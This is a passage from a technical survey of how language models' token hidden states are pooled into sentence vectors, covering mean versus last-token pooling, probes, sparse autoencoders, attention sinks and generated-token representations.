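$$d_\mu = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{4}, \qquad d_\Sigma = \frac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

The researchers first rescale each text's token vectors so that their average has length 1. Both distances then lie between 0 and 1 if the spread is not too large. If each text is treated as a Gaussian cloud of tokens, the sum of the two distances is a quarter of the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Mean pooling keeps $d_\mu$ and discards $d_\Sigma$. The factor $(1 - d_\mu)$ reduces the score when the averages are already far apart.

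In the example, both averages are (1, 0), so $d_\mu = 0$. The tokens of the first text vary only in the second coordinate, with a variance of 1, and those of the second text do not vary at all. This gives

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_\Sigma = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad (1-0)\times 0.25 = 0.25.$$

Hara and colleagues computed the score for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They used encoders, which turn a text into vectors but do not generate text, and compared four pretrained encoders with eight versions that had gone through contrastive fine-tuning. This training moves the averaged vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts farther apart.

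| Pretrained encoder | Average score | Average score after contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193; E5-base 0.029; GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313; E5-small 0.099; GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Seven of the eight fine-tuned models scored lower than the models they came from, and one scored higher. The difference was large for the E5 and GTE models and small for the two in the bottom rows. One pair of unrelated texts, one about Virginia Woolf's novel *Night and Day* and the other about a man born in Charlottetown, scored 0.618 in BERT and 0.024 in GTE-base. BERT gave the texts similar averages with different spreads, whereas GTE-base gave them different averages.

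The fine-tuned models avoid collapse mainly because the token vectors within each text lie close together, so averaging them loses little spread. By Hara and colleagues' measure, attention draws the tokens of a text together at every layer in both BERT and GTE-base. The residual stream also carries forward the spread from earlier layers, but in some of GTE-base's later layers this spread is smaller relative to the layer's output. Hara and colleagues leave open why training brings the token vectors closer together. One possible reason is that contrastive training adjusts only the average, which is more reliable when the tokens agree with one another.

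Across the twelve models, those with less collapse tended to perform better on a benchmark of 41 tasks (rank correlation −0.678). This is weak evidence that avoiding collapse improves performance, because contrastive fine-tuning could improve both separately. The score can also miss information lost in averaging. With fixed word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average and the same covariance matrix, so their collapse score is 0 even though averaging has erased the difference between them.

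These findings don't transfer directly to generative models such as DeepSeek-V3. In encoders like BERT, every token can attend to the whole text, and contrastive training favors similar token vectors. In a generative model, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, and the model must predict a different word at each position, which favors vectors that differ. The pretrained encoders, with scores from 0.117 to 0.396, are probably the closer comparison.

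### Pooling for trained probes

Training a linear probe is another way to test the last token. Distances between whole vectors reflect all the variation in them, but a linear probe learns which direction matters and can ignore much of the rest. If averaging helps mainly by removing noise, it should help a probe less. Three studies from 2026 compared pooling rules for probes, and none found that averaging was best overall.

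The arithmetic of a linear probe shows when averaging should hurt. With a probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t,$$

so the score of the average is the average of the token scores. A property that shows up at every token survives averaging, but one that shows up at a single token out of forty shrinks to a fortieth.

Averaging generally did worse than taking the last token at identifying rhetorical questions. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from ones that ask for information, using Twitter and Reddit posts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random rhetorical question scores above a random information-seeking one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the simplest probe, the difference between the two class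 averages, averaging and the last token both reached about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers. In deeper layers the last token generally did better, at about 0.8. Probes fitted by logistic regression or a similar method reached 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter with the last token, and averaging never surpassed them. Results from averaging also fluctuated strongly from layer to layer on Reddit.

The researchers suggest that averaging dilutes the signal when a question has a lot of text around it. With the simplest probe, they also tried averaging only the last 5 or 10 tokens, or only the tokens of the question. On Twitter, these rules often did as well as taking the last token, and sometimes slightly better in middle layers. In the Twitter inputs, the question comes after the preceding tweet, so the last few tokens belong to the question. On Reddit, where the input was a whole paragraph, these rules were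 generally less stable than taking the last token and often worse.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models at a relative depth of about 0.44. They included max pooling, which in their version scores every token with the probe and keeps the highest score. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Its AUROC was already between 0.957 and 0.983, so another rule could improve on it only slightly.

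Max pooling lowered AUROC by 0.043 to 0.101 in all six comparisons, partly because Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the direction to last tokens and then applied it to every token. They fitted a new direction for mean pooling, which makes that comparison fairer. Averaging lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, though none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. The two tasks may differ because reviewers express sentiment throughout a review, whereas a single word at the end can make a statement false.

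Another version of max pooling builds a vector from the largest value in each dimension. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) compared it with mean pooling and taking the last token for detecting whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance matters. They tested four models on each of the three topics and picked the rule with the highest validation accuracy in each of the twelve cases. They picked max pooling in six cases, the last token in five and mean pooling in one.

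The margins were narrow. For environmental sentences in Qwen-3-8B, accuracy was 0.951 with the last token, 0.950 with max pooling and 0.942 with mean pooling. For social sentences in the same model, it was 0.922 with max pooling, 0.911 with mean pooling and 0.903 with the last token. The count slightly understates mean pooling's performance because the researchers resolved ties in favour of the other two rules. These probes combined scores from nearly all layers, so the results don't show at which depth each rule works best.

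Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt that asked about the topic and typically ended with a phrase such as "Final answer:". The last token therefore came after the sentence, at the point where the model was about to answer. This also gave it an advantage that it lacks when plain sentences are compared, but made it more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across seven prompts about governance, the accuracy of the last-token probe varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 for the mean-pooled probe.

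Mean pooling was better at measuring how much of a text concerns a topic. The researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with a varying number of sentences on the topic and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean pooling and 0.61 to 0.89 for the rule that had been best at detection. This is expected from the formula for a linear probe, since each additional sentence on the topic adds its share to the average.

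The probe results support the idea that averaging helps translation scores partly by removing noise. Once a probe has been trained to pick out the relevant direction, the last token usually works about as well as the average, or better. But each probe tests for one property that the researchers chose in advance, while matching translations requires everything that distinguishes one sentence from a thousand others. The last token could represent truthfulness well and still lose many of those details.

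### Turn-averaged sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

$$\hat{x} = Mz, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Each column of $M$ is one direction, called a feature, and $z$ holds the strength of each feature. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second term keeps most entries of $z$ at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses this form, while other versions limit the number of active features. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

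Most sparse autoencoders learn from individual tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) note that the resulting features often capture only specific tokens or very local concepts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) instead averaged the hidden states over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained the autoencoder on those averages.

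The full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which about 128 were active per input. The conversations contained 266 million tokens in 1.58 million turns, or about 168 tokens per turn. For a turn of that length, a researcher has about 128 active features to interpret with the averaged version and about 21,500 activations with the per-token version.

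In one example, the puzzle was to find the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, a property of the whole exchange rather than of any single word.

Der and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two kinds of features. Using only the features, Claude picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent of the time with per-token features. The per-token features often contained particular words or phrases from the turn, which makes the turn easy to identify. But when asked which features described a turn more completely, Claude chose the turn-averaged ones 77 percent of the time.

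Averaging evidently removed details that identify a text and made its general character easier to find. The evidence is preliminary, as Anthropic notes about all the posts in that update, and the preference rests on one language model's judgement. If the pattern holds, the success of averaging on translations is weaker evidence that it preserves precise meaning, because two sentences with the same general character could end up close together after averaging even if they make different claims.

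### When pooling changes the layer profile

In DeepSeek-V3, the middle layers were best under every rule, but other data show that the rule can change the shape of the whole curve. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied what happens when a user tells a model not to mention something. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added "Do not mention white bear". At each of the model's 32 layers, a probe estimated how strongly the hidden states represented the forbidden concept. The researchers then subtracted the estimate for the same prompt without the instruction.

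With the last token, the difference peaked at 0.278 in layer 3 and faded in deeper layers. With mean pooling, it peaked at 0.632 in layer 1 and stayed high through nearly the whole network. The last-token result suggests that the model briefly represents the forbidden concept and then suppresses it, while the mean-pooling result suggests that the concept stays represented almost to the end.

The position of the forbidden words probably explains much of the contrast. An average over the prompt includes the tokens "white bear", which a probe can recognise in layer 1, before the model has done much processing. Pooling only the tokens associated with the concept made the difference larger still, at 0.810 in layer 4. The researchers also tested instructions that described the concept without naming it, such as a request not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". With the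 last token, the effect of these instructions again peaked early and faded, but the largest difference reported for them, 0.529, came at layer 32. The position effect remains even when the concept isn't named, because the average still includes the words of the description.

Both curves may be accurate for the positions they cover. The tokens that name or describe the concept can keep representing it through all 32 layers, while the last token represents it only briefly.

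## How a token's position limits what it can represent

The layer curves for "white bear" and for the last token of a prompt differ partly because the words differ, but position itself also limits what a hidden state can contain. Because of the causal mask, the first position in a six-token sentence can represent only the first token, while the last can represent all six. Adding layers doesn't change this, because every layer applies the same mask. The last position is limited in a different way, because the model also uses it to predict the next word.

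### A word whose sense comes later

Replacing "rules" with "birds" in "We must carefully observe the rules" changes only the last of the six hidden states. If $h_6$ is the hidden state at "rules" and $h'_6$ the one at "birds", the two averages differ by

$$\bar{h} - \bar{h}' = \frac{h_6 - h'_6}{6}.$$

The model can represent that "observe" means "obey" once it reaches "rules", but the other five vectors in the average cannot reflect this. In "These are the rules we must observe", "rules" comes before "observe", so the hidden state at "observe" can represent the right sense.

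Probes for ambiguity show a similar difference between positions. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tests whether a probe can tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. At layer 6, probes on the last noun reached 0.83 accuracy in Llama-3 and 0.93 in Gemma, and accuracy kept rising in later layers. Probes on the first verb and first noun reached only 0.6 to 0.69 and stopped improving in the middle layers. At the first layer, probes failed at every position, so the identity of the last noun can't explain its advantage.

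Modal verbs such as "must" are ambiguous too. "They must leave" can express an obligation, while "They must be tired" expresses an inference. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) compares causal models with masked models, which can also use the words after the verb. The causal models did worse on sentences without preceding context, and adding such context helped them. The paper attributes the gap to the causal models' lack of access to the words after the verb, although the two kinds of model also differ in training.

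When the words that settle an ambiguous word's meaning come before it, a causal model separates the senses, but more at some layers than others. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares the same word in different contexts in three causal models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B. The word's hidden states were most distinct in the middle layers and partly converged in the late layers, where the models' next-word predictions differed most. Similar vectors in a late layer are therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the distinction.

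The last position can have the opposite problem, with similar vectors for sentences that mean different things. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger that ends with a CEO announcing that the deal was "done", and one about an operation that ends with a surgeon announcing that the procedure was "done". Just before "done", the model must predict nearly the same continuations in both sentences, so training could make the two hidden states similar.

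*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) offers some evidence of this limit. It uses hidden states to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. With Qwen3.5-9B, averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a step found the right step 39.15 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 29.10 percent when using only the last token's state. The gap was about ten points on two other datasets and zero on a fourth. According to the paper, the final token's state "mostly reflects what comes next".

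### How much of each token reaches the sentence vector

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, study how much a sentence vector changes when the embedding $x_i$ of one input token changes slightly. For a text of $n$ tokens with final hidden states $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and average $\bar{y}$, they prove

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le K_L\, A_{n,i}, \qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial \bar{y}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le \frac{K_L}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{j,i}.$$

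The matrix $A$ describes how information moves between positions. Within a layer, each position's new value comes partly from other positions through attention and partly from its own old value through the residual stream. Ding and colleagues write these shares as a matrix whose rows sum to 1, then multiply the matrices of all the layers to get $A$. The entry $A_{n,i}$ is the total weight of all routes by which information can pass from token $i$ to token $n$. The constant $K_L$ covers the feed-forward steps and normalisations and is the same in both bounds. The proof treats attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they change with the input.

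A model with three tokens and two layers shows what the bounds imply. Suppose each position attends equally to itself and to all earlier positions, and there is no residual term. Each layer then has the matrix $M$, and $A = M^2$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \\ \tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{1}{3} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.61 & 0.28 & 0.11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

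The bottom row shows that the last token weights the three inputs 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The mean over positions weights them 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so the sentence vector favours the first token even more. This happens because all three positions can draw on the first input, but only the last can draw on the third. A mean over $n$ positions therefore always gives the final input $1/n$ of the weight it has in the last-token representation. This matters when the final word settles an ambiguity, as "rules" does.

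When the residual term is as strong as attention, the weights on the three inputs become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 for the last token, and 0.59, 0.27 and 0.15 for the mean. The second input now has slightly more weight in the mean than in the last token, while the third still has much less.

Ding and colleagues conclude that mean pooling is more robust because its bound depends on a whole column of $A$ and not on a single entry. They cite a limiting case in which repeated mixing shifts all the weight to the first token, so that $A_{n,i}$ goes to zero for every other input. But in that limit the other entries in those columns also go to zero, and so does the bound for the mean. After ten layers of the toy model without a residual term, the second input has a weight of about 0.002 in the last token and 0.001 in the mean. Both bounds are upper bounds, so a higher one does not guarantee that more information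 gets through.

Their experiments are stronger evidence for averaging than the theorem is. On SciFact, where the task is to find scientific abstracts that support or refute a claim, Mistral-7B scored 42.10 out of 100 with the mean and 0.35 with the last token. On sentence similarity, the last token's performance fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the inputs. The information may still have reached the last token. A change of prompt can make that token far more useful, as the results on one-word summaries below show, so its poor performance may be due in large part to what the model is preparing to predict there.

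### How well one token predicts another

The token-to-token Information Imbalance that Acevedo and colleagues computed gives some idea of how far information does travel. It scores how well the last token's neighbours predict those of the token $\tau$ positions earlier, and lower values mean better prediction:

$$\Delta\!\left(h_T \to h_{T-\tau}\right).$$

In DeepSeek-V3, the reach was about five tokens in the first layers and grew with depth. Prediction was best in roughly layers 37 to 55 of 61. It was worse in Italian, and also in Llama3-8b. The two models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so size may not be the cause of Llama3-8b's worse result.

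A low score in the direction from the last token to an earlier one is consistent with the causal mask, because the later position can take in information from the earlier one, but it doesn't show that the earlier token represents the whole sentence. For example, across a collection of sentences, the hidden state at "rules" could predict which other sentences have similar vectors at "observe", even though the vector at "observe" doesn't specify which sense of the word is meant.

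A low score doesn't prove that attention copied information between the two positions, because each could encode the topic independently from the tokens before the earlier one. Acevedo and colleagues note that the layers and models with the most consistent tokens also tend to match translations well, and suggest that long-range correlation between tokens may be a sign of good representations. Pooling nearby positions in these layers therefore combines partly repeated information, and each position still lacks information about the tokens after it.

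### The first token as an attention sink

Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, although its hidden state contains no information about the rest of the text. Researchers call this position an attention sink because it attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when there is no useful information to move. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the sink as a way for a head to do approximately nothing. The head can put most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector, so it adds little to the residual stream.

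The first token's hidden state also becomes extremely large in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the vector's length (its norm) jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A few of the vector's numbers, which researchers call massive activations, account for most of this increase.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the growth back to the causal mask. Because the first token attends only to itself, each attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. In early layers, this turns the vector towards a particular direction $s$. A feed-forward step then adds approximately

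$$\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$$

to certain numbers $k$ in the vector, where $h$ is the normalised hidden state and $\lambda_k$ is very large. The residual stream carries these values forward until a late layer adds equally large values of the opposite sign.

Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98 percent of the items developed massive activations in every model. In Qwen3-8B, 151,830 of 151,936 did, with the large values appearing in layer 7 and disappearing in layers 35 and 36. Running the example sentence through this model without a special start token should therefore produce a very large vector at "We" across most of the network.

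Researchers still dispute the details of the mechanism. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and traces the effect to a single number in the input to the feed-forward step. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the activations emerge abruptly in one layer, and reports that their direction then stays stable and reduces the diversity of the representations.

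Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but sinks don't require massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of the first layer's feed-forward step at the first token of Llama3-8B, and both disappeared. Sun and colleagues trained new models with an extra normalisation after each step. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Llama3-8B evidently relies on massive activations to create its sinks, but a model trained differently can form them without activations that large.

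A vector this large can dominate the average of a sentence's hidden states. Suppose each sentence has six tokens. The first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and is the same in every sentence, while the other five have length 1 and are at right angles to it. Two sentences then have averages with a cosine similarity above 0.9999, even if their other five tokens have nothing in common. Subtracting the mean of these averages across all sentences removes the first token's contribution if every sentence has the same number of tokens.

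Comparing sentences by the average of their token vectors doesn't work if the sentences vary in length. A first token with a vector of norm 1,000 contributes a vector of norm $1{,}000/40 = 25$ to the average over a 40-token sentence, but one of norm 12.5 over 80 tokens. The difference of 12.5 is much larger than the ordinary tokens' combined contribution, which has norm at most 1. Each sentence's nearest neighbours would then be sentences of similar length, and since long sentences tend to have long translations, a score could rise without any match in meaning. Acevedo and colleagues largely avoided this problem by averaging only the last 20 tokens of sentences that had at least 40.

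The first token can dominate measurements of how much the hidden states within a text vary. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length, which is more than 99.999 percent in the six-token example. A curve showing that representations become "compressed" in the middle layers may therefore mostly reflect this one token.

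Excluding the first token's hidden state when averaging is easy, and it is safer than removing the token from the input. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing a start token can substantially degrade models that rely on it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that all the Gemma models it tested were worse at predicting the next word without that token. Excluding the first position may still leave some outliers. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at full stops and line breaks, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies further sinks in certain models. A researcher can find these outliers by checking the length of every vector before pooling.

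### Giving earlier positions access to later words

An experiment confirms that the causal mask keeps the first token uninformative. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt at one chosen layer and left the mask in place everywhere else. They then tried to identify which of 500 inputs the token's hidden state came from, by comparing it with the average hidden state of each input's other tokens. At the best layers, this succeeded 68 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. The change also helped on text tasks. With it, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.86 across four benchmarks, compared with 57.26 for the next best method. Later tokens attended less to the first one after the change, so the gain may come partly from their attending more to the rest of the prompt.

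Repeating the text achieves something similar without changing the model. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) instructs the model to rewrite a sentence, gives it the sentence twice, and averages only over the second copy. The second "observe" can then attend to the first "rules". Ding and colleagues tested whether this access helps, using four tasks that compare similarity scores with human ratings. Repetition scored 68.00, but the score fell to 54.25 when they stopped the second copy from attending to the first. Blocking a different part of the attention pattern lowered it only to 67.89.

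In Ding and colleagues' retrieval tests, repetition took four times the memory and about three times as long, and it didn't always improve results. With Mistral-7B, it raised the score on questions about COVID-19 from 26.02 to 39.13 but lowered the SciFact score from 42.10 to 28.93.

Token prepending, which takes less computation, puts a placeholder at the front of the text and, before each of several layers, overwrites it with the hidden state of the last token. Every position can then attend to a summary of the whole text. A single vector may be too small to summarize a long document, so Ding and colleagues give each sentence its own placeholder and copy all the sentence summaries to the front. They copy the hidden state at each sentence's final token, usually a punctuation mark, because attention maps suggested that these tokens gather information from the words before them. Splitting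 the text at sentence boundaries also worked better than splitting at fixed intervals. Both results make it more plausible that studies lose a useful summary when they discard final punctuation.

Their method raised Mistral-7B's SciFact score from 42.10 to 46.67 and took 18 percent longer than ordinary averaging. On long documents of up to 8,192 tokens, using Gemma2-9B, it beat ordinary averaging by less than 0.6 points on three of four datasets and by 3.4 on the other. On short-sentence similarity it scored 53.64, while repetition scored 64.46. *Causal2Vec* (2025) describes a variant in which a small additional encoder without a causal mask produces the summary token. The variant then concatenates the final hidden states of that token and the end token.

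Another approach changes what the model has to predict at the last position. The prompt contains a request for a sentence's meaning "in one word" and stops before the answer, so the next word the model predicts is a summary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 14 tasks, this raised the last token's average score from 33.05 to 43.55 in Llama-2 7B and from 23.93 to 41.77 in Qwen-3 8B. One-word summaries suit short sentences better than documents, and in Ding and colleagues' tests, a prompt of this kind scored 67.89 on sentence similarity, ahead of repetition, but only 8.15 on retrieval, against 21.11 for repetition. Tokens generated after the text can also draw on all of it, and Wang and colleagues found that averaging over them worked better than using any single one.

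*LLM-based Embeddings*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes reading a different vector altogether. Zhang and colleagues take the value vectors $v_n^\ell$, which attention passes between positions, and average them over the $N$ tokens and a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$V = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n^\ell.$$

The table gives some of their results for Llama-2 7B. SciFact measures retrieval and STS-B measures agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity. Higher is better in every column.

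| Sentence vector | SciFact | STS-B | Average of 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, last layer | 2.17 | 45.72 | 33.05 |
| Mean of hidden states, selected layers | 0.26 | 12.33 | 33.14 |
| Weighted mean of hidden states, last layer | 38.89 | 58.01 | 40.46 |
| Last token after a one-word prompt | 27.16 | 75.32 | 43.55 |
| Mean over the second copy of a repeated text | 25.61 | 71.94 | 46.54 |
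| Mean of attention values, selected layers | 54.58 | 63.03 | 52.25 |
| Attention output at the last token, with a prompt about what follows | 51.40 | 73.36 | 54.98 |

The causal mask still limits attention values. A value vector is a linear function of the normalised hidden state at the same position, so it can't contain anything that the hidden state lacks. The values at "observe" are still identical in the sentences about rules and birds. The improvement must come from changing which information most affects the distances between vectors.

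Zhang and colleagues argue that a sentence's meaning is reflected in the continuations it makes likely, and that a token influences those continuations through its values. The first token may also help explain the advantage of averaging values instead of hidden states. Its hidden state is enormous but its value vector is very short, so averaging values would remove the distortion described above. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation. In Llama-2 7B, the massive activations last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32, and averages of hidden states did very badly on SciFact when they came from selected layers but much better when they came from the last layer alone. The last-layer average also weighted its tokens differently, which may account for part of the gap. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how much of the advantage is due to the values themselves.

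The choice of vector also changed how performance varied across layers. Zhang and colleagues cut long texts in two and tested whether the vector for the first part could find the matching second part. Performance rose steadily with depth when they used attention values. With averaged hidden states, it was good only in the earliest layers, then dropped quickly and partially recovered near the end. That drop and recovery resemble the rise and fall of the massive activations. The two parts also usually differed in length, and a first token with massive activations distorts an average most when lengths differ.

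## Tokens the model reads and tokens it writes

A model that answers a prompt computes hidden states for two kinds of token. Prompt tokens come from outside and stay fixed whatever the model does. A generated token is one the model has chosen itself, and it becomes part of the context for every token after it. For a prompt $p$ and generated tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

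$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(p, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

Here $f_\ell$ stands for everything the model computes up to layer $\ell$. If a model wrongly writes that a Dublin power station is in Toronto, it computes all its later hidden states from text that contains this error.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, describes the two phases of inference. In the prefill phase, the model processes all prompt tokens in parallel and stores their attention keys and values. In the decode phase, it processes one generated token at a time and reuses the stored keys and values. Both phases apply the same layers and the same causal mask. If a researcher gives the prompt and the answer back to the model as a single text, the hidden states are the same, apart from rounding errors. Any difference between the hidden states of prompt tokens and generated tokens must therefore come from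 which tokens the text contains, what precedes them, and how closely they match the model's own predictions.

These differences can affect the model's behavior. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, recorded hidden states at generated positions while models worked on tasks such as arithmetic and common-sense questions. They looked for directions along which the states varied in every task. Removing those directions during generation lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions far more than removing a matched set of other directions. Removing directions estimated from the last prompt position often did not have the same effect. Each prompt has only one last position but many generated ones, so the greater variety of generated positions may explain part of the gap.

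### Averaging over a generated description

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) directly compared the tokens a model reads with those it writes. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images from Wikipedia, told it to imagine what each scene would look like, and collected the hidden states of the first 128 tokens it wrote. The model ran in thinking mode, in which it reasons in writing before it answers. In the published sample about the Poolbeg power station, the model is still reasoning when the 128 tokens run out.

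The researchers then computed debiased CKA between the last layer's hidden states and the vectors that DINOv2, a model trained only on images, produced for the pictures. Qwen3-14B never received the pictures.

The mean over all 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.351 for max pooling, 0.293 for an attention-weighted mean, and 0.291 for the best single token. Across five runs with different random choices of tokens, the scores varied by less than 0.01. The mean over prompt tokens scored 0.184, no better than single tokens near the end of the prompt.

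Three further tests used the same captions and pictures. The first measured neighbourhood overlap with ten neighbours. The second identified the first neighbour in each caption's list that was also a neighbour of the picture. The third compared how the two models group the items into clusters.

| Vector for each caption | Shared neighbours (of ten) | Median rank of first shared neighbour | Cluster agreement |
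|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of generated tokens | 12.1% | 7 | 0.311 |
| Mean of caption tokens | 7.8% | 12 | 0.213 |
| Last caption token | 6.2% | 19 | 0.222 |
| Last generated token | 2.9% | 39 | 0.130 |

The last generated token was the worst on all three, although Wang and colleagues found that single generated tokens generally have a higher CKA than single prompt tokens. The last token probably did badly because the 128-token limit cuts the text off at an arbitrary point, where the model may be predicting a word with little connection to the picture.

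### What the other tokens contribute

Wang and colleagues argue that different generated tokens contain complementary information. To test this, they averaged the first, middle and last third of each text separately and mixed the three vectors in 210 different proportions:

$$\bar{h}(w) = w_1 \bar{h}^{(1)} + w_2 \bar{h}^{(2)} + w_3 \bar{h}^{(3)}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

Mixtures of all three thirds aligned better with the images than any single third did. Mixing also improved alignment when the researchers divided the thirds further, and when they mixed three separate answers to the same prompt. The result also held for mathematics problems and science questions, where the reference was the correct solution, and for protein names, where the reference was the protein's structure.

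Noise could also explain this result, as it could for averaged translations. Even if all three thirds contained the same information, each with independent noise, mixing them would cancel some of the noise and raise alignment.

The researchers added random noise to the averaged vectors to test whether noise reduction alone could explain the benefit of averaging. The noise lowered alignment when each caption was paired with its own picture, but made no difference when they shuffled the pairs. They concluded that noise reduction alone could not explain the benefit. The control does rule out the possibility that averaging raises the score between any two unrelated sets of vectors. But averaging could still help by reducing noise around shared information, because in that case too, added noise would lower alignment only for the true pairs.

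The experiment with captions for separate regions of an image is better evidence. The model wrote about three regions of the same picture, and a mixture of the three texts aligned better with the whole picture than any one of them did. However, the texts contained different information only because the captions did. To test whether the thirds of a single answer are complementary, one could train probes for specific properties, such as colour or location, on each third. The thirds would be complementary if colour were consistently easier to read from one and location from another.

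### Phases during generation

Qwen3-14B typically opens with generic text, then repeats the prompt, gives background on the subject and finally describes the scene itself. Averaged over the 1,024 captions, alignment has phases that correspond to these stages, and it rises as the text gets closer to the subject.

Wang and colleagues tested whether particular phrases cause such rises by switching off thinking mode, so that the model answered directly, and inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer. Alignment jumped at this phrase, although it contains nothing about the scene. They interpret the jump as a change in the model's internal state that precedes any relevant words in the output.

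A more specific explanation would be that the phrase works like the request for a one-word summary. The causal mask lets the hidden state at "know" draw on the entire caption, and the most likely next words are facts about the caption's subject. Inserting phrases of the same length that set up a different continuation, such as the opening of a joke, would test this.

Wang and colleagues also had models read each other's texts. The phases disappeared when Qwen3-14B read text by OLMo3-7B-Think and when OLMo3 read text by Qwen3. The researchers conclude that the phases depend on how a model processes its own tokens. The cause could be how well the text fits the reading model's predictions. It can't be authorship itself, because a model computes the same hidden states when it reads its own text back as when it wrote it. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which are closely related, produced very similar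 curves and phases, while gpt-oss-20B produced a clearly different curve for text by Qwen3-14B.

### Probes followed through a model's reasoning

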